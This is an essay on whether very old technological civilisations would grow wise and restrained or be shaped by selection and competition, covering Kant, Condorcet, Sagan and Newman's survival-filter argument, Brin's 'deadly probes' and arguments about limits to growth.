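# Would a Million Years of Technology Make a Civilisation Wise? Convergence, Restraint and Competition in the Long Run

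## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Philosophers, astronomers and economists have asked what becomes of intelligent, tool-building life if it lasts a very long time. One popular answer is that it grows wise. After a million years of technology, a civilisation would understand far more than humans do, its members would have come to want much the same things, and it would refrain from conquest and from using up everything within reach. The rival answer is that competition determines the outcome, so whatever survives and spreads best will eventually predominate, whether or not it is wise.

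The futurist Allen Tough confidently defended the hopeful view in *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?* He held that most civilisations in the Galaxy are at least 10,000 years ahead of humanity, and that the "cardinal principle" of their conduct is probably to avoid unnecessary harm and interference. His evidence was thin. Besides searching the literature, he held mock meetings, two alone at home with a tape recorder and two with students in Toronto, in which everyone spoke as an advanced extraterrestrial. This is a reasonable way to collect possibilities, but the opinions came from twentieth-century humans imagining themselves wiser. Several people have tried to give the claim better support.

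### How long a million years is, and why others might be that old

*Dust to Dust* (2026), a paper on the relics that dead civilisations might leave, gives round figures for the human past: about 100 years of radio, 10,000 of farming and 100,000 of recognisably modern behaviour. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, points out that all of farming is one per cent of a million years. If the million years were a day, farming would take up about fourteen minutes and radio about nine seconds. Tough urges caution in guessing across such gaps, since ten thousand years ago nobody had writing, wagon wheels or tame cattle, and a list of today's inventions would have sounded ridiculous.

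One reason to expect other civilisations to be old is that most Earth-like planets are probably older than Earth. Rocky planets need elements heavier than helium, which stars had to make first, but too much of this material favours giant planets that drift inward and destroy the small ones. Lineweaver, in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, combined both effects with the history of star formation. He estimated that 74 ± 9 per cent of Earth-like planets are older than Earth, and that the average one is 1.8 billion years older. For our own Galaxy, *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015) estimates that about 77 per cent of the stars that might host complex life are older than the Sun. Estimates of how much older they are range from about 1 billion to about 3 billion years, depending on how many heavy elements a planet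 is assumed to need, so a million years is small by comparison.

A planet's age is not a civilisation's age. The other part of the reason is statistical. The astronomer Carl Sagan observed that other civilisations are unlikely to be at our level of technology, and that we could not detect less advanced ones. In *Contact Inequality*, Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) modelled this by assuming that a civilisation's risk of ending is the same every year, like that of a decaying atom, so that lifetimes $L$ follow the distribution $\frac{1}{\tau}e^{-L/\tau}$ with mean $\tau$. Most civilisations are then short-lived. But one that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to exist when somebody looks, so among those we could detect, the distribution becomes $\frac{L}{\tau^2}e^{-L/\tau}$, with mean $2\tau$. They compare this to an old forest, where trees over 1,000 years old might be one per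 cent of all that ever grow but ten per cent of those standing.

If we observe such a civilisation at a random moment in its life, the chance that it is already more than $a$ years old is $e^{-a/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the mean detectable lifetime. Frank Drake, who founded the modern search, guessed that this mean was about 10,000 years, according to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025). On that figure, a civilisation we find has a 99 per cent chance of being older than our century of radio, but its chance of being older than a million years is $e^{-100}$, which is effectively zero. With a mean of 100,000 years, the chance that it is older than a million years is still only about 1 in 22,000, and with a mean of a million years it is 37 per cent. A civilisation we find is therefore very likely to be older than ours, but whether it is likely to be more than a million years old depends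 on the mean lifetime, which is uncertain.

The assumption of constant risk may be wrong. Kipping and colleagues concede that civilisations that have lasted a long time may have learned how to survive, or that new technology may keep adding dangers. If even a few civilisations get past the dangerous stage, they can make up most of those alive at any given time. For example, if 99 in every 100 end after 1,000 years and one lasts a million, the long-lived ones account for 91 per cent of the total.

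There is also evidence against such long lifetimes. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, argue that if intelligent life is common, the absence of any contact so far limits lifetimes to about 5,000 years at most. They present this as an upper bound, not a forecast, and the limit is higher if intelligent life is rare. Million-year civilisations may therefore not exist, so the question is what a civilisation would be like if it did last that long.

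### Convergence of what?

Convergence means that agents or civilisations with different starting points come to resemble one another. People who say that advanced civilisations converge may be talking about abilities, beliefs, values or behaviour, and an argument for one kind of convergence often doesn't support the others.

Convergence of capabilities is fairly plausible if it doesn't require the machines to look alike. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, gives the example of the Polynesian outrigger and the Viking longship, which are quite different designs for crossing open sea. He expects the complex technologies of isolated civilisations to differ even more, because there are more ways to build a complex thing than a simple one.

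There is a stronger reason to expect civilisations to agree about the physical world. Nielsen argues that any civilisation able to search for others or travel between the stars must have developed something like science, whatever its motive. These civilisations would all correct their mistakes by testing their beliefs against the same physics. Philosophers dispute whether there are also moral facts that would let everyone correct their moral mistakes.

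Values are the things an agent wants for their own sake. Shared knowledge does not obviously settle them, since a doctor and a poisoner can agree on every fact about arsenic. Conduct is distinct from values, because people can behave alike while wanting different things. Drivers in Britain all keep to the left, although they are going to different places. Wanting the same thing does not guarantee peace either, since two drivers may want the same parking space.

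Civilisations can therefore converge on the same goals or conduct without converging on good ones. Lane discusses an example from the novelist Liu Cixin, who compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters. Each civilisation hides, and destroys any other it finds, because it cannot be sure what the other will do or become. Their conduct would be nearly identical, and terrible, even if their values had nothing in common.

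Convergence within one civilisation also differs from convergence between civilisations that never met. Members of one society copy, teach, trade with and conquer each other, and any of these can produce agreement whether or not the thing agreed on is true or good. If civilisations without contact end up alike, it must be because they face the same physical limits or strategic problems, or perhaps because they found the same truths. Global fashions in law or dress are therefore weak evidence about what a separate civilisation would come to value.

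### Older versions of the hope

In his 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, Kant argued that selfish rivalry drives progress, so people need not be good to begin with. They want company but also want everything their own way, a combination he called "unsocial sociability". The resulting rivalry overcomes their laziness and makes them develop their talents, much as trees in a forest grow straight because each must reach past its neighbours for light. It also makes life without law unbearable, so people accept law. States then go through the same process. War, armaments and debt exhaust them until they form a league of nations, a step they could have seen the need for by reason alone at the start.

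Kant's confidence in the outcome rests on the premise that nature does nothing in vain, so a creature's capacities must some day develop fully. Few biologists would now accept this. Without it, he thought, history might be mere chance, and discord might be preparing "a hell of evils". But the mechanism does not depend on the premise, because ruinous competition can give rivals on any planet a reason to stop. Kant did not think that stopping would make them moral. He judged his contemporaries cultured, even over-civilised, but still a long way from morality. In a note he admitted to knowing nothing about "dwellers on other planets", but wondered whether each of them might fulfil its destiny in one lifetime, whereas humans can do so only as a species.

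The French mathematician Condorcet thought knowledge would drive moral progress. In *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, the last chapter of a book published in 1795, after his death, he argued that people mostly do wrong because they mistake their own interest. Better understanding, better laws and wider education should therefore improve conduct, since he thought nature had joined "truth, happiness, and virtue" by an unbreakable chain. Nations would learn to see war as the worst of crimes. He also answered the objection that a happier population would outgrow its food supply. He replied that long before that point, people would understand that they owe future generations happiness and not mere existence.

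Condorcet also illustrates how agreement can come about for reasons other than insight. He expected most peoples to adopt European enlightenment from books, faster than Europe had worked it out. He thought some of the rest would dwindle as civilised nations repelled them, and might "wholly disappear". If a world reaches consensus partly because those who differed have disappeared, that consensus is weak evidence of who was right.

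The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) applied the idea on a cosmic scale. He believed evolution is heading for a final unification of minds, which he named the Omega Point. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences* he described humanity's "convergent nature" as leading to "a point of collective reflection". He thought crowding would drive this process, because people on a closed globe cannot get away from each other, so contact and shared thought keep growing. He doubted that humanity would have come to much if it had been free to spread over an unlimited surface. This is a problem for applying his idea to a spacefaring civilisation, which has that freedom. Scientists were harsh about the rest of his theory. In a 1961 review, quoted in the blog post *P B Medawar in 1960* (2023), the biologist Peter Medawar called most of Teilhard's main book "nonsense".

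The search for extraterrestrial intelligence gave these speculations a practical use. The search began with Drake's experiment in 1960 and has found nothing in more than sixty years, as *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) recounts. Anyone planning a search has to guess how long civilisations last and how they behave, and the failure to find anything also needs explaining. In 1973 John Ball proposed that advanced civilisations know about us but leave us alone, as if we were in a zoo, which assumes restraint on a galactic scale. Sagan and William Newman later argued that aggressive civilisations do not survive.

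A more recent literature starts from humanity's own prospects. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Lane quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If so much depends on the long run, it is urgent to know where it tends to lead. Some of the answers are bleak. Nick Bostrom, for example, describes scenarios in which evolution eliminates what makes life worth living.

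### Selection, commons and goals

The bleak answers mostly begin with selection, the process by which types that survive, grow or spread better make up a larger share of the whole over time. On a shopping street, cafés that cover their rent stay open and the others close, so after twenty years most are profitable, even if no owner ever learned anything. Selection requires only that types differ and that their differences persist or get copied, so it works on customs and firms as well as genes.

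Given enough time, a small growth advantage can turn a rare type into the majority. A type that starts as one in 10,000 and grows one per cent faster per generation than everything else makes up about two thirds of the total after 1,000 generations. With human generations of 25 years, that takes 25,000 years, a fortieth of the million. This arithmetic doesn't determine which traits win. If restraint helps a civilisation survive, selection favours restraint, which is why optimists also appeal to selection.

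The tragedy of the commons is a different trap, which arises when many people share a resource and each gains by taking more, but they all share the resulting harm. For example, ten friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. A dish that costs an extra £20 is worth only £5 more to you, but it adds £2 to your share, so you order it. Everyone else does the same, and each of you pays an extra £20 for £5 worth of pleasure. You may all see this coming, but foreseeing it doesn't help unless you can also make an agreement and keep to it, so a very knowledgeable civilisation could still ruin itself.

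The last distinction is between final goals, which are wanted for themselves, and instrumental goals, which are wanted for what they bring. If a woman saves money to visit her daughter, the visit is a final goal and the money is an instrumental one. Lane argues that we can know nothing of an alien civilisation's final goals (he calls them ultimate) but can still predict some of its instrumental ones, because almost any purpose is easier to achieve if you continue to exist and have resources. Agents with no values in common might therefore pursue the same means.

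Lane does not expect advanced civilisations to spread everywhere. Moving matter between stars takes more resources than making things at home, so he thinks they would mainly want information and would watch others while staying hidden. He also takes seriously the possibility that they would strike first to protect themselves. The same two instrumental goals could lead to restraint or attack, depending on the resources required and on what each side fears.

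### The two cases

The optimistic case starts from survival. A civilisation that can cross interstellar space can also destroy itself, so one that has survived a million years has presumably found some way to use its power safely. It has had time to run into the limits of growth, to think hard about what it wants, and to learn that bargains usually do less damage than wars. These pressures don't depend on the accidents of human history, so they should act on any civilisation.

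The competitive case holds even if nobody is foolish or wicked. Suppose nearly every civilisation, or nearly every group within one, becomes wise and stops expanding. The few that keep expanding will eventually own most of what exists. Fear works in a similar way. Lane notes that if a single civilisation in the Galaxy came to believe in the dark forest, the others would be living in one whether they believed in it or not. Optimists therefore need restraint to be almost universal and to last, because a single exception could defeat their case unless the restrained are able and willing to stop it. Tough allowed for such intervention. His benign extraterrestrials may use force, even harmfully, against a civilisation whose attack would threaten an advanced species.

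## Does survival weed out the aggressive?

If violent civilisations nearly always destroyed themselves before they could spread, optimists would have few exceptions to worry about. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that this is roughly what happens. Their paper, "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence", answered the physicist Frank Tipler, who took the absence of alien machines in the solar system as evidence that humans are alone in the Galaxy. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson quotes the central passage, which argues as follows:

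1. Advanced technology brings weapons that can destroy a whole civilisation.
2. Civilisations prone to territoriality, aggression and violence "do not long survive" once they have such weapons.
3. The survivors are therefore peaceful, and "pre-adapted to live with other groups in mutual respect".
4. Settling much of the Galaxy takes a very long time, so the only civilisations that last long enough to do it are the ones least likely to do it by conquest.

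The first and least controversial step in the argument is that a rash new species can bring disaster on itself and its planet. David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, agrees with this in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, though he doubts that older species are necessarily wiser.

The fourth step draws on Newman and Sagan's *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), which treats settlement as a kind of diffusion, with equations that biologists use for animals dispersing into new territory. In this model, only worlds near the frontier send out settlers, and a new colony needs a long time to build up before it can send out its own. Newman and Sagan calculated that settlers from the nearest civilisation would have reached Earth only if that civilisation had lasted at least 30 million years, or about 13 billion if its population did not grow at all.

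The slowness matters because of an objection from Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that nobody else is out there. He said self-destruction explains the absence of visitors only if it happens to every civilisation. If expansion is quick, a single survivor can fill the Galaxy, and Hart thought ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in under a million years. But if settlers need 30 million years just to reach their neighbours, a few violent civilisations can survive for a long time without reaching anyone else. Newman and Sagan also estimated that, with a million civilisations in the Galaxy, about 100 might be in contact with a rival interstellar empire if each lasted a million years, and none if each lasted 100,000. So if war is "an illness which is outgrown" within the first 100,000 years or so, there are no interstellar wars.

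### The odds of lasting a million years

A civilisation with a one per cent risk of destroying itself each century has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years, which is longer than the history of writing. But its chance of surviving a million years, or 10,000 centuries, is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, which is about 2 in $10^{44}$. Even if every star in the observable universe had such a civilisation, we should expect none of them to last that long.

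For an even chance of lasting a million years, a civilisation's annual risk $r$ of ending must satisfy $(1-r)^{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{2}$, so $r$ is about 7 in 10 million. That is roughly 145 times lower than a risk of one per cent a century.

The risk doesn't have to be that low from the start, though. Suppose it begins at one per cent per century and halves every thousand years. The first thousand years then carry about a 10 per cent risk, the next thousand about 5 per cent, and so on, which leaves about an 82 per cent chance of surviving the full million years. But a civilisation can't stay as dangerous to itself as it was when it first built the weapons. The solid part of the argument is that anything that has lasted a million years on one planet has almost certainly found some way to make its own destruction very unlikely.

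Small differences in risk also add up to enormous differences in survival, so the filter can reverse the initial proportions. In the table's example, 99 per cent of a billion civilisations are aggressive and one per cent are restrained. In the third column, an aggressive civilisation has a one in a million chance of lasting a million years and a restrained one has a one in a hundred chance, so about 990 aggressive and 100,000 restrained civilisations survive. In the last column, the aggressive have spread to many stars and survive as often as the restrained, so they still make up 99 per cent of the survivors.

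| | At the start | Survivors if aggression is usually fatal | Survivors if the aggressive spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 990 million | 990 | 9.9 million |
| Restrained | 10 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Restrained share | 1% | 99% | 1% |

These figures are invented, but they show that Sagan and Newman's argument depends on peaceful civilisations surviving far more often than aggressive ones. The argument can work even if few civilisations start out peaceful. In this example the restrained start out outnumbered 99 to 1 but survive 10,000 times as often, so they end up outnumbering the aggressive by about 101 to 1. If the aggressive had a survival chance of about 1 in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the two groups would end up equal. If both survived equally often, the survivors would be as aggressive as the original population.

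### Escaping by spreading out

A violent civilisation on one planet can die all at once, but if it has spread to several planets, a war that kills everyone on one may leave the others untouched.

An aggressive people can improve its odds of survival by settling other worlds, without becoming more peaceful. Suppose it runs the same one per cent risk per century on every world, so that a world lasts 10,000 years on average, and each world founds an average of one lasting colony before it dies. If worlds die independently and there are always empty ones to settle, the standard mathematics of random births and deaths gives about a 1 in 100 chance that at least one world in the line is still alive after a million years, compared with 2 in $10^{44}$ for a single planet. If each world founds two colonies on average, the chance is about one half.

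Two colonies in 10,000 years is not a lot by Newman and Sagan's own standards. For their low estimate of emigration, they assumed that a ship of about 10,000 people would launch every century, which they thought would be very difficult in the next few centuries but not absurd. They also allowed that young civilisations might have empires of tens or even hundreds of thousands of worlds. They used a human example to show how a line of colonies can outlive its members. The Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, the Iberians reached America, and the United States now explores the solar system, long after Phoenicia disappeared.

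Sagan and Newman can reasonably reply that the weapons come before the starships. Humans built nuclear weapons in 1945 and still have no self-supporting settlement beyond Earth. A violent species therefore has to survive a dangerous period on one planet, when it could destroy itself. The share that survives depends on the annual risk and the length of the wait. If the first independent colonies take 500 years, about 0.7 per cent survive at a risk of one per cent per year, and about 61 per cent at 0.1 per cent per year. Even 0.7 per cent is too high for the argument, at least with the proportions in the table, because if those aggressive civilisations then lasted, they would make up more than 98 per cent of all survivors.

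The other reply is that violent colonies would not die independently, because they would attack each other. Turner (2017), in *Galactic Colonization and Competition in a Young Galactic Disk*, uses equations like those of ecology to argue that clashes between colonising civilisations would probably keep them from filling the Galaxy. This would limit how much of the Galaxy the aggressive hold, but the rest would not necessarily belong to peaceful civilisations, since much of it might stay empty.

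### What else could keep a civilisation alive

Survival also isn't proof of wisdom, because a civilisation may survive by luck. Sagan himself wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in a passage reproduced on the web page *Self destruction*, that some civilisations set limits on what may be done and pass safely through their time of perils. Others, he wrote, are "not so lucky or so prudent" and perish.

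Humanity's record so far looks rather like this. Nielsen imagines an alien who visits Earth around the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and returns about fifty years later. The risk of nuclear war has fallen, but he says this is not because of any successful planetary effort to ensure survival. Wars have become more limited in scope and scale but are as common as ever. He says pollution also fell mainly because efficiency saved money.

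Luck can't explain surviving for a million years, however. A civilisation may get through a few crises by chance, but the odds of getting through 10,000 dangerous centuries that way are the 2 in $10^{44}$ given above. Luck matters mostly in the early period, when the risk is high. After that, something has to keep the risk low, though it might not be something Sagan and Newman would admire.

They claim that the peaceful adaptation must apply "with very high precision, to every state and every individual", because one person with a terrible enough weapon could destroy the whole civilisation. If ten billion people each had such a weapon, an even chance of lasting a million years would require each person's chance of using it to be below about 7 in $10^{17}$ per year. It is hard to believe that any upbringing could make people that reliable. Keeping the weapons away from nearly everyone and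 watching those who might build them seems more plausible, and a tyranny could do this at least as well as a free society. Newman and Sagan came close to this idea in 1978, when they suggested that a very advanced civilisation might enforce restraint on everyone else through an "absolutely stringent galactic hegemony", including a ban on colonising inhabited planets.

Newman and Sagan also described a civilisation that stays at home because its members are afraid of dying. If a species abolished disease and ageing, accidents would be the main thing left to fear, and starships are dangerous. To the extent that a taste for risk is inherited, it would die out over time. They thought the result might be a society with a "profound commitment to stasis". Such a society would be harmless to its neighbours and might last a very long time, even if its members respected no one.

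If defences such as shelters and interceptors improved faster than weapons, a violent society might also survive constant fighting. Selection against aggression would then stop. Peoples who had been restrained while aggression was dangerous might well stay that way, but they would no longer need restraint to survive.

### Peace at home and conduct towards outsiders

The third step has the biggest gap. Even if the filter does select for groups that can live together under the threat of mutual destruction, it tests only how they treat rivals who can hit back, so surviving it doesn't show how they would treat anyone who can't.

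Human societies have often shown restraint toward some people while attacking others. Imperial Rome kept long periods of peace within its borders while it conquered people beyond them. Since 1945 the major nuclear powers have avoided all-out war with each other, but several have invaded countries without nuclear weapons. The nuclear evidence covers only about eighty years and one species, but it is our only case of a civilisation living with weapons that could destroy it. The caution learned so far seems to depend a good deal on who the opponent is, and a civilisation a million years ahead of its neighbours would have little to fear from them.

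Sagan and Newman could reply that a lasting peace needs more than deterrence. A civilisation whose deterrence fails once in a thousand years won't last a million, so the survivors would need habits of mutual respect that held even when nobody was afraid, and these might well extend to strangers. That's possible, but a civilisation that respected all those it counts as members, and nobody else, would survive just as well. Sagan was more careful about motives in a letter to the *New York Times* in January 1983, which followed an editorial about the danger of stronger civilisations preying on weaker ones. He thought some of the editorial's fears unwarranted, but began by admitting that "We do not know the motives of extraterrestrial civilizations", according to The Planetary Society's *The Planetary Report* (1983), which reprinted the exchange.

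Brin (1983), in *The Great Silence*, surveyed explanations for the lack of visible aliens. He relied on a principle of non-exclusiveness, that diversity will prevail unless something enforces conformity. An explanation is therefore suspect if it needs every civilisation to behave in the same way. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecture summary of the paper, applies this principle to the claim that all civilisations destroy themselves. It argues that the claim's supporters can cite little beyond a vague "aggressive instinct", and that a small minority of long-lived survivors would be enough to dominate the Galaxy.

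Sagan and Newman could agree so far, since they also think a minority survives. But diversity among the survivors is a problem for their view. If one civilisation in 10,000 were xenophobic and sent out self-replicating machines to destroy any species they found using radio, that would be enough to silence everybody else. Brin called this "Deadly Probes", and his conclusions, printed in Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984), list it as one of only two hypotheses wholly consistent with both observation and non-exclusiveness. The other is ecological ruin, and he found both depressing.

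Deadly probes also avoid the filter, because their makers don't have to survive. A violent species could launch them a century before it destroyed itself, and the probes would carry on. In their fourth step, Sagan and Newman assume that a species has to live long enough to spread through the Galaxy, which is true of settlers but not of probe makers.

Brin refused to assume that old civilisations are wiser than humans, but he did not conclude that they are all dangerous. He thought noble ones might have appeared, and that an early one might have taught later species to respect young life. The silence could then come from older civilisations keeping quiet so as not to disturb younger ones. This hope depends on one influential civilisation happening to be good, whereas Sagan and Newman's depends on a pressure that acts on all civilisations.

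### Astronomers as social theorists

Astronomers have thought carefully about where planets form, and engineers about what starships would cost, but Hanson objects that people searching for aliens have mostly relied on "astronomer's intuitive theories of the nature of societies" to predict what civilisations would choose to do. He noticed that certain assumptions tend to go together. People who expect life to fill every available niche also tend to assume cheap travel, rising wealth and fast population growth, and conclude that aliens must be rare or they would be here. People who expect aliens to be common tend to assume expensive travel and limited wealth, and to treat recent human growth as an aberration. Hanson puts Newman and Sagan in this second camp, along with Michael Papagiannis, who thought limits to growth would have a similar civilising effect.

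He wanted more formal theory, particularly economics, because it shows which assumptions lead to which conclusions. This is a fair demand, since Sagan and Newman's passage moves from "did not destroy itself" to "respects others" in half a sentence, and a formal model would have had to include that step as an explicit assumption. The subject was also neglected. In *Correlation vs causation*, Brin (2014) says that only a couple of the roughly one hundred explanations for the silence he had catalogued by then concerned how societies organise themselves.

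But Sagan and Newman's argument relies less on intuition than Hanson's description suggests. They reason that civilisations differ, that some types die out more often, and that the survivors are therefore unrepresentative, so they don't need to assume that advanced beings are nice. Hanson uses the same kind of reasoning when he models a race to colonise. His model leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend a settlement, so it is little help in judging whether aggressive settlers would wipe each other out. The two sides disagree mainly about whether selection happens before a species leaves its planet or afterwards, at the frontier.

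In *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning (2006) objects to the view of history behind such arguments. She warns against "master narratives", which reduce the whole human past to one story and then extend it to other worlds. Her oldest example is the astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who in 1698 reasoned from dark spots on Jupiter to clouds, from clouds to rain and plants, and from there to animals, rational beings, farming, war and geometry. Huygens admitted that his whole argument would fail if one of his principles about other planets was wrong, but he had no such worries about his assumptions about culture.

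Sagan described humanity as passing through a technological adolescence, in which a species must either mature or destroy itself. Guillermo Lemarchand later tried to measure how long this period lasts, using projections of population growth, the statistics of past wars and the spread of democracy. He concluded that humanity's adolescence began after the Second World War and might end after the middle of this century. He also inferred that the average civilisation able to communicate between the stars lasts at least 150 to 200 years.

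Denning thinks each part of this needs an argument. Adolescence is a metaphor from human biology, and she doubts it is the best way to understand social upheaval. Human teenagers mostly turn into adults of a familiar kind, but nobody has ever seen an adult civilisation. It may also be an accident of our history that we learned to destroy ourselves at about the same time as we learned to send signals into space. And fitting a curve to the past doesn't explain what produced it. Human societies haven't all followed a single track either. Many peoples with the same abilities as everyone else lived well with simple tools until outsiders forced them to change, and some archaeological evidence suggests that people took up farming and settled life as a last resort when their environment worsened.

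Sagan and Newman can accept most of this. A filter doesn't need every species to follow one path, and it works better if they follow many, because there is more to select from. Peoples who never build powerful technology aren't counterexamples, since they will never threaten themselves with it or cross the Galaxy. Denning also defends bold guessing in this field. She says historians have to be cautious because they can rarely test their theories, whereas a successful search would test the astronomers' guesses.

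Her criticism is more damaging to the assumption, used in the table above, that a civilisation stays either aggressive or restrained for a million years. Human societies change much faster. Scandinavia went from Viking raids to hosting peace talks in about a thousand years, with several warlike centuries in between. If a typical civilisation changed character every few thousand years, it would do so hundreds of times in a million years, and a single violent phase could be enough to destroy it.

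One reply is that survival also selects for constancy, so a civilisation that has lasted a million years is both peaceful and very unlikely to relapse. Such constancy would be hard for any society to achieve. *On Expansion into the Galaxy* (Centauri Dreams, 2005) quotes a paper saying that we don't yet know enough to say whether humans will ever produce a society that stays stable for a thousand to a million years at a high level of technology, or whether such a society would want to expand peacefully.

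## Do limits to growth teach restraint?

Even a civilisation that never destroys itself in war can't keep growing as humanity has in recent centuries. Several writers have hoped that civilisations learn restraint from this limit. In their view, a civilisation that reaches it will collapse unless it learns to want less, so the very old ones must have learned to do so.

### How soon growth runs out

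Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power. If that grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or roughly tenfold each century, it would equal all the sunlight striking Earth after about 400 years, the Sun's entire output after about 1,350, and the output of a galaxy of 100 billion Suns after about 2,500. Astronomers call these stages Types I, II and III, after a scale that Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. Slower growth would only delay them. At one per cent a year, humanity would reach Type I in roughly 600 years, Type II in 3,000 and Type III in 5,000, according to Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021).

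Nobody could reach the galactic stage on either schedule, because the Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and nothing travels faster than light. Heat would limit growth on the home planet sooner. Nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat, so if its fusion reactors produced as much power as its planet absorbs from its star, the planet would have to radiate twice as much. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so that temperature would rise by a factor of $2^{1/4}$, or 19 per cent. Earth would warm by roughly 50°C, and at 2.3 per cent growth a year this would happen in less than 400 years.

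Moving into space cannot sustain exponential growth indefinitely. A civilisation that spreads in every direction at the speed of light $c$ fills a volume of $\frac{4}{3}\pi(ct)^3$ after $t$ years. The volume's annual growth rate is $3/t$, which falls below 2.3 per cent after about 130 years, to 0.3 per cent after 1,000 years and to 0.0003 per cent after a million. Any million-year-old civilisation has therefore stopped growing exponentially, whatever its character.

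But slow growth isn't the same as restraint, which means choosing not to use an available power. A civilisation that spreads at nearly the speed of light and uses up everything behind its frontier has a tiny growth rate, yet it takes everything it can reach. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* treats the Kardashev scale as a "luminosity limit", the most a civilisation could harvest, rather than a forecast. The hopeful argument works only if civilisations have some reason to stop well short of that limit.

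### Adapt or collapse

The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that limits to growth act as a kind of natural selection, favouring civilisations that replace material growth with non-material goals. In *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations* (1988), he added that a civilisation could last one to ten million years only with practically zero growth in everything that uses matter or energy. He reasoned that hauling resources between stars is unrealistic, so each civilisation has to live off its own system. He may be right about hauling, but settlers can use resources where they find them instead of bringing them home.

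Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) made a more cautious case in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens even though they have had plenty of time to cross the Galaxy. Hart had assumed that aliens would spread through the Galaxy as humans spread over the Earth. Haqq-Misra and Baum replied that human populations that grow exponentially have often, and perhaps always, done so unsustainably, while others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, do not grow exponentially. Aliens might likewise grow slowly, or grow fast and then collapse. The lack of any sign of them would then show only that nobody has sustained exponential growth across the Galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum did not claim to have proved that humanity must slow its growth, since the limit might lie far beyond one planet.

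Wright and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I*, object that this argument confuses how fast one civilisation grows with how fast its colonies multiply. A world with a stable population can still launch a ship. They calculate that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly by cosmic standards if every colony sent out just one ship every 10,000 years, for any reason. Sustainable worlds would make better colonisers because they would last long enough to keep launching ships. Settlers would not need to be short of room, since ships could never carry enough people to relieve overcrowding. Wright and colleagues argue that Europeans founded their overseas colonies mainly because they had learned to cross oceans.

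Limits to growth may therefore lead a civilisation to use only what each world can sustain, without giving it any reason to stop expanding to other worlds.

### Burnout or awakening

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, offer a mathematical account of why growth should end in a crisis. They start from research on cities by Luis Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, crime and total energy use rise faster than population. A city twice as large has about 2.3 times as much of these things, which is about 15 per cent more per head. Bettencourt's growth equation is

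$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{Y_0}{E}N^{\beta} - \frac{R}{E}N$$

where $N$ is the population, $Y_0N^{\beta}$ is what it brings in, $R$ is the cost of keeping one person and $E$ is the cost of adding one. If $\beta$ were exactly 1, growth would be exponential. In cities it is about 1.2, so the growth rate itself rises as the city grows, and the equation gives an infinite population in a finite time. Ignoring upkeep, a population that starts out growing at one per cent a year gets there in 500 years.

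No city grows to infinite size. It runs short of resources first, and then it either declines or finds an innovation that lets it keep growing. Each new cycle of growth starts from a larger population, so the next crisis comes sooner. A tenfold increase in population shortens the interval by 37 per cent. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the whole planet into one such city, and that crises will eventually arrive faster than anyone can innovate, which they call burnout. The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation sees where it is heading and deliberately puts stability and well-being ahead of growth. It has to understand the problem and work out what to do before burnout arrives, and it may not have time for both.

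Wong and Bartlett cite some partial precedents. Governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, agreed a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000. Bhutan pursues "Gross National Happiness" instead of gross domestic product, though Wong and Bartlett concede that it may be an isolated case. These examples show that people can act on a forecast of disaster, at least when the harm has a clear cause and a bearable remedy, but none of them required a large society to give up growth.

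They also say there is no evidence yet for the hypothesis as a whole. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, doubt that we can learn much about civilisations from a pattern in cities. Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá all declined, but human civilisation didn't collapse with them, because their neighbours and successors took over their knowledge and resources. The pattern also varies between countries, since the exponent for crime is about 0.87 in India and above 1 in the United States. And societies at different stages can learn from each other's mistakes. Recent history also fits the model badly. The world has become far more connected since the 1960s, yet its population growth rate has more than halved.

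Even if the model is right, we can learn little from it about whether civilisations become wise. Wong and Bartlett point out that expansion ends whether a civilisation collapses or gives up growth for stability, so the sky would look just as quiet if almost all of them collapsed.

### Reasons to stay small

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks advanced civilisations may stay small because other goals matter more to them than expansion. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star and treats every limit as something to overcome, with a "city-state", which tries to use what it has as well as possible, especially for computing, and willingly accepts some limits. Staying small makes sense if a civilisation mainly wants to think, because the parts of a mind spread over several stars would take years to exchange a message. In a passage quoted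 by Centauri Dreams (2008), Ćirković complains that even enthusiasts for a posthuman future expect posthumans to pursue the same old Darwinian aims by new means.

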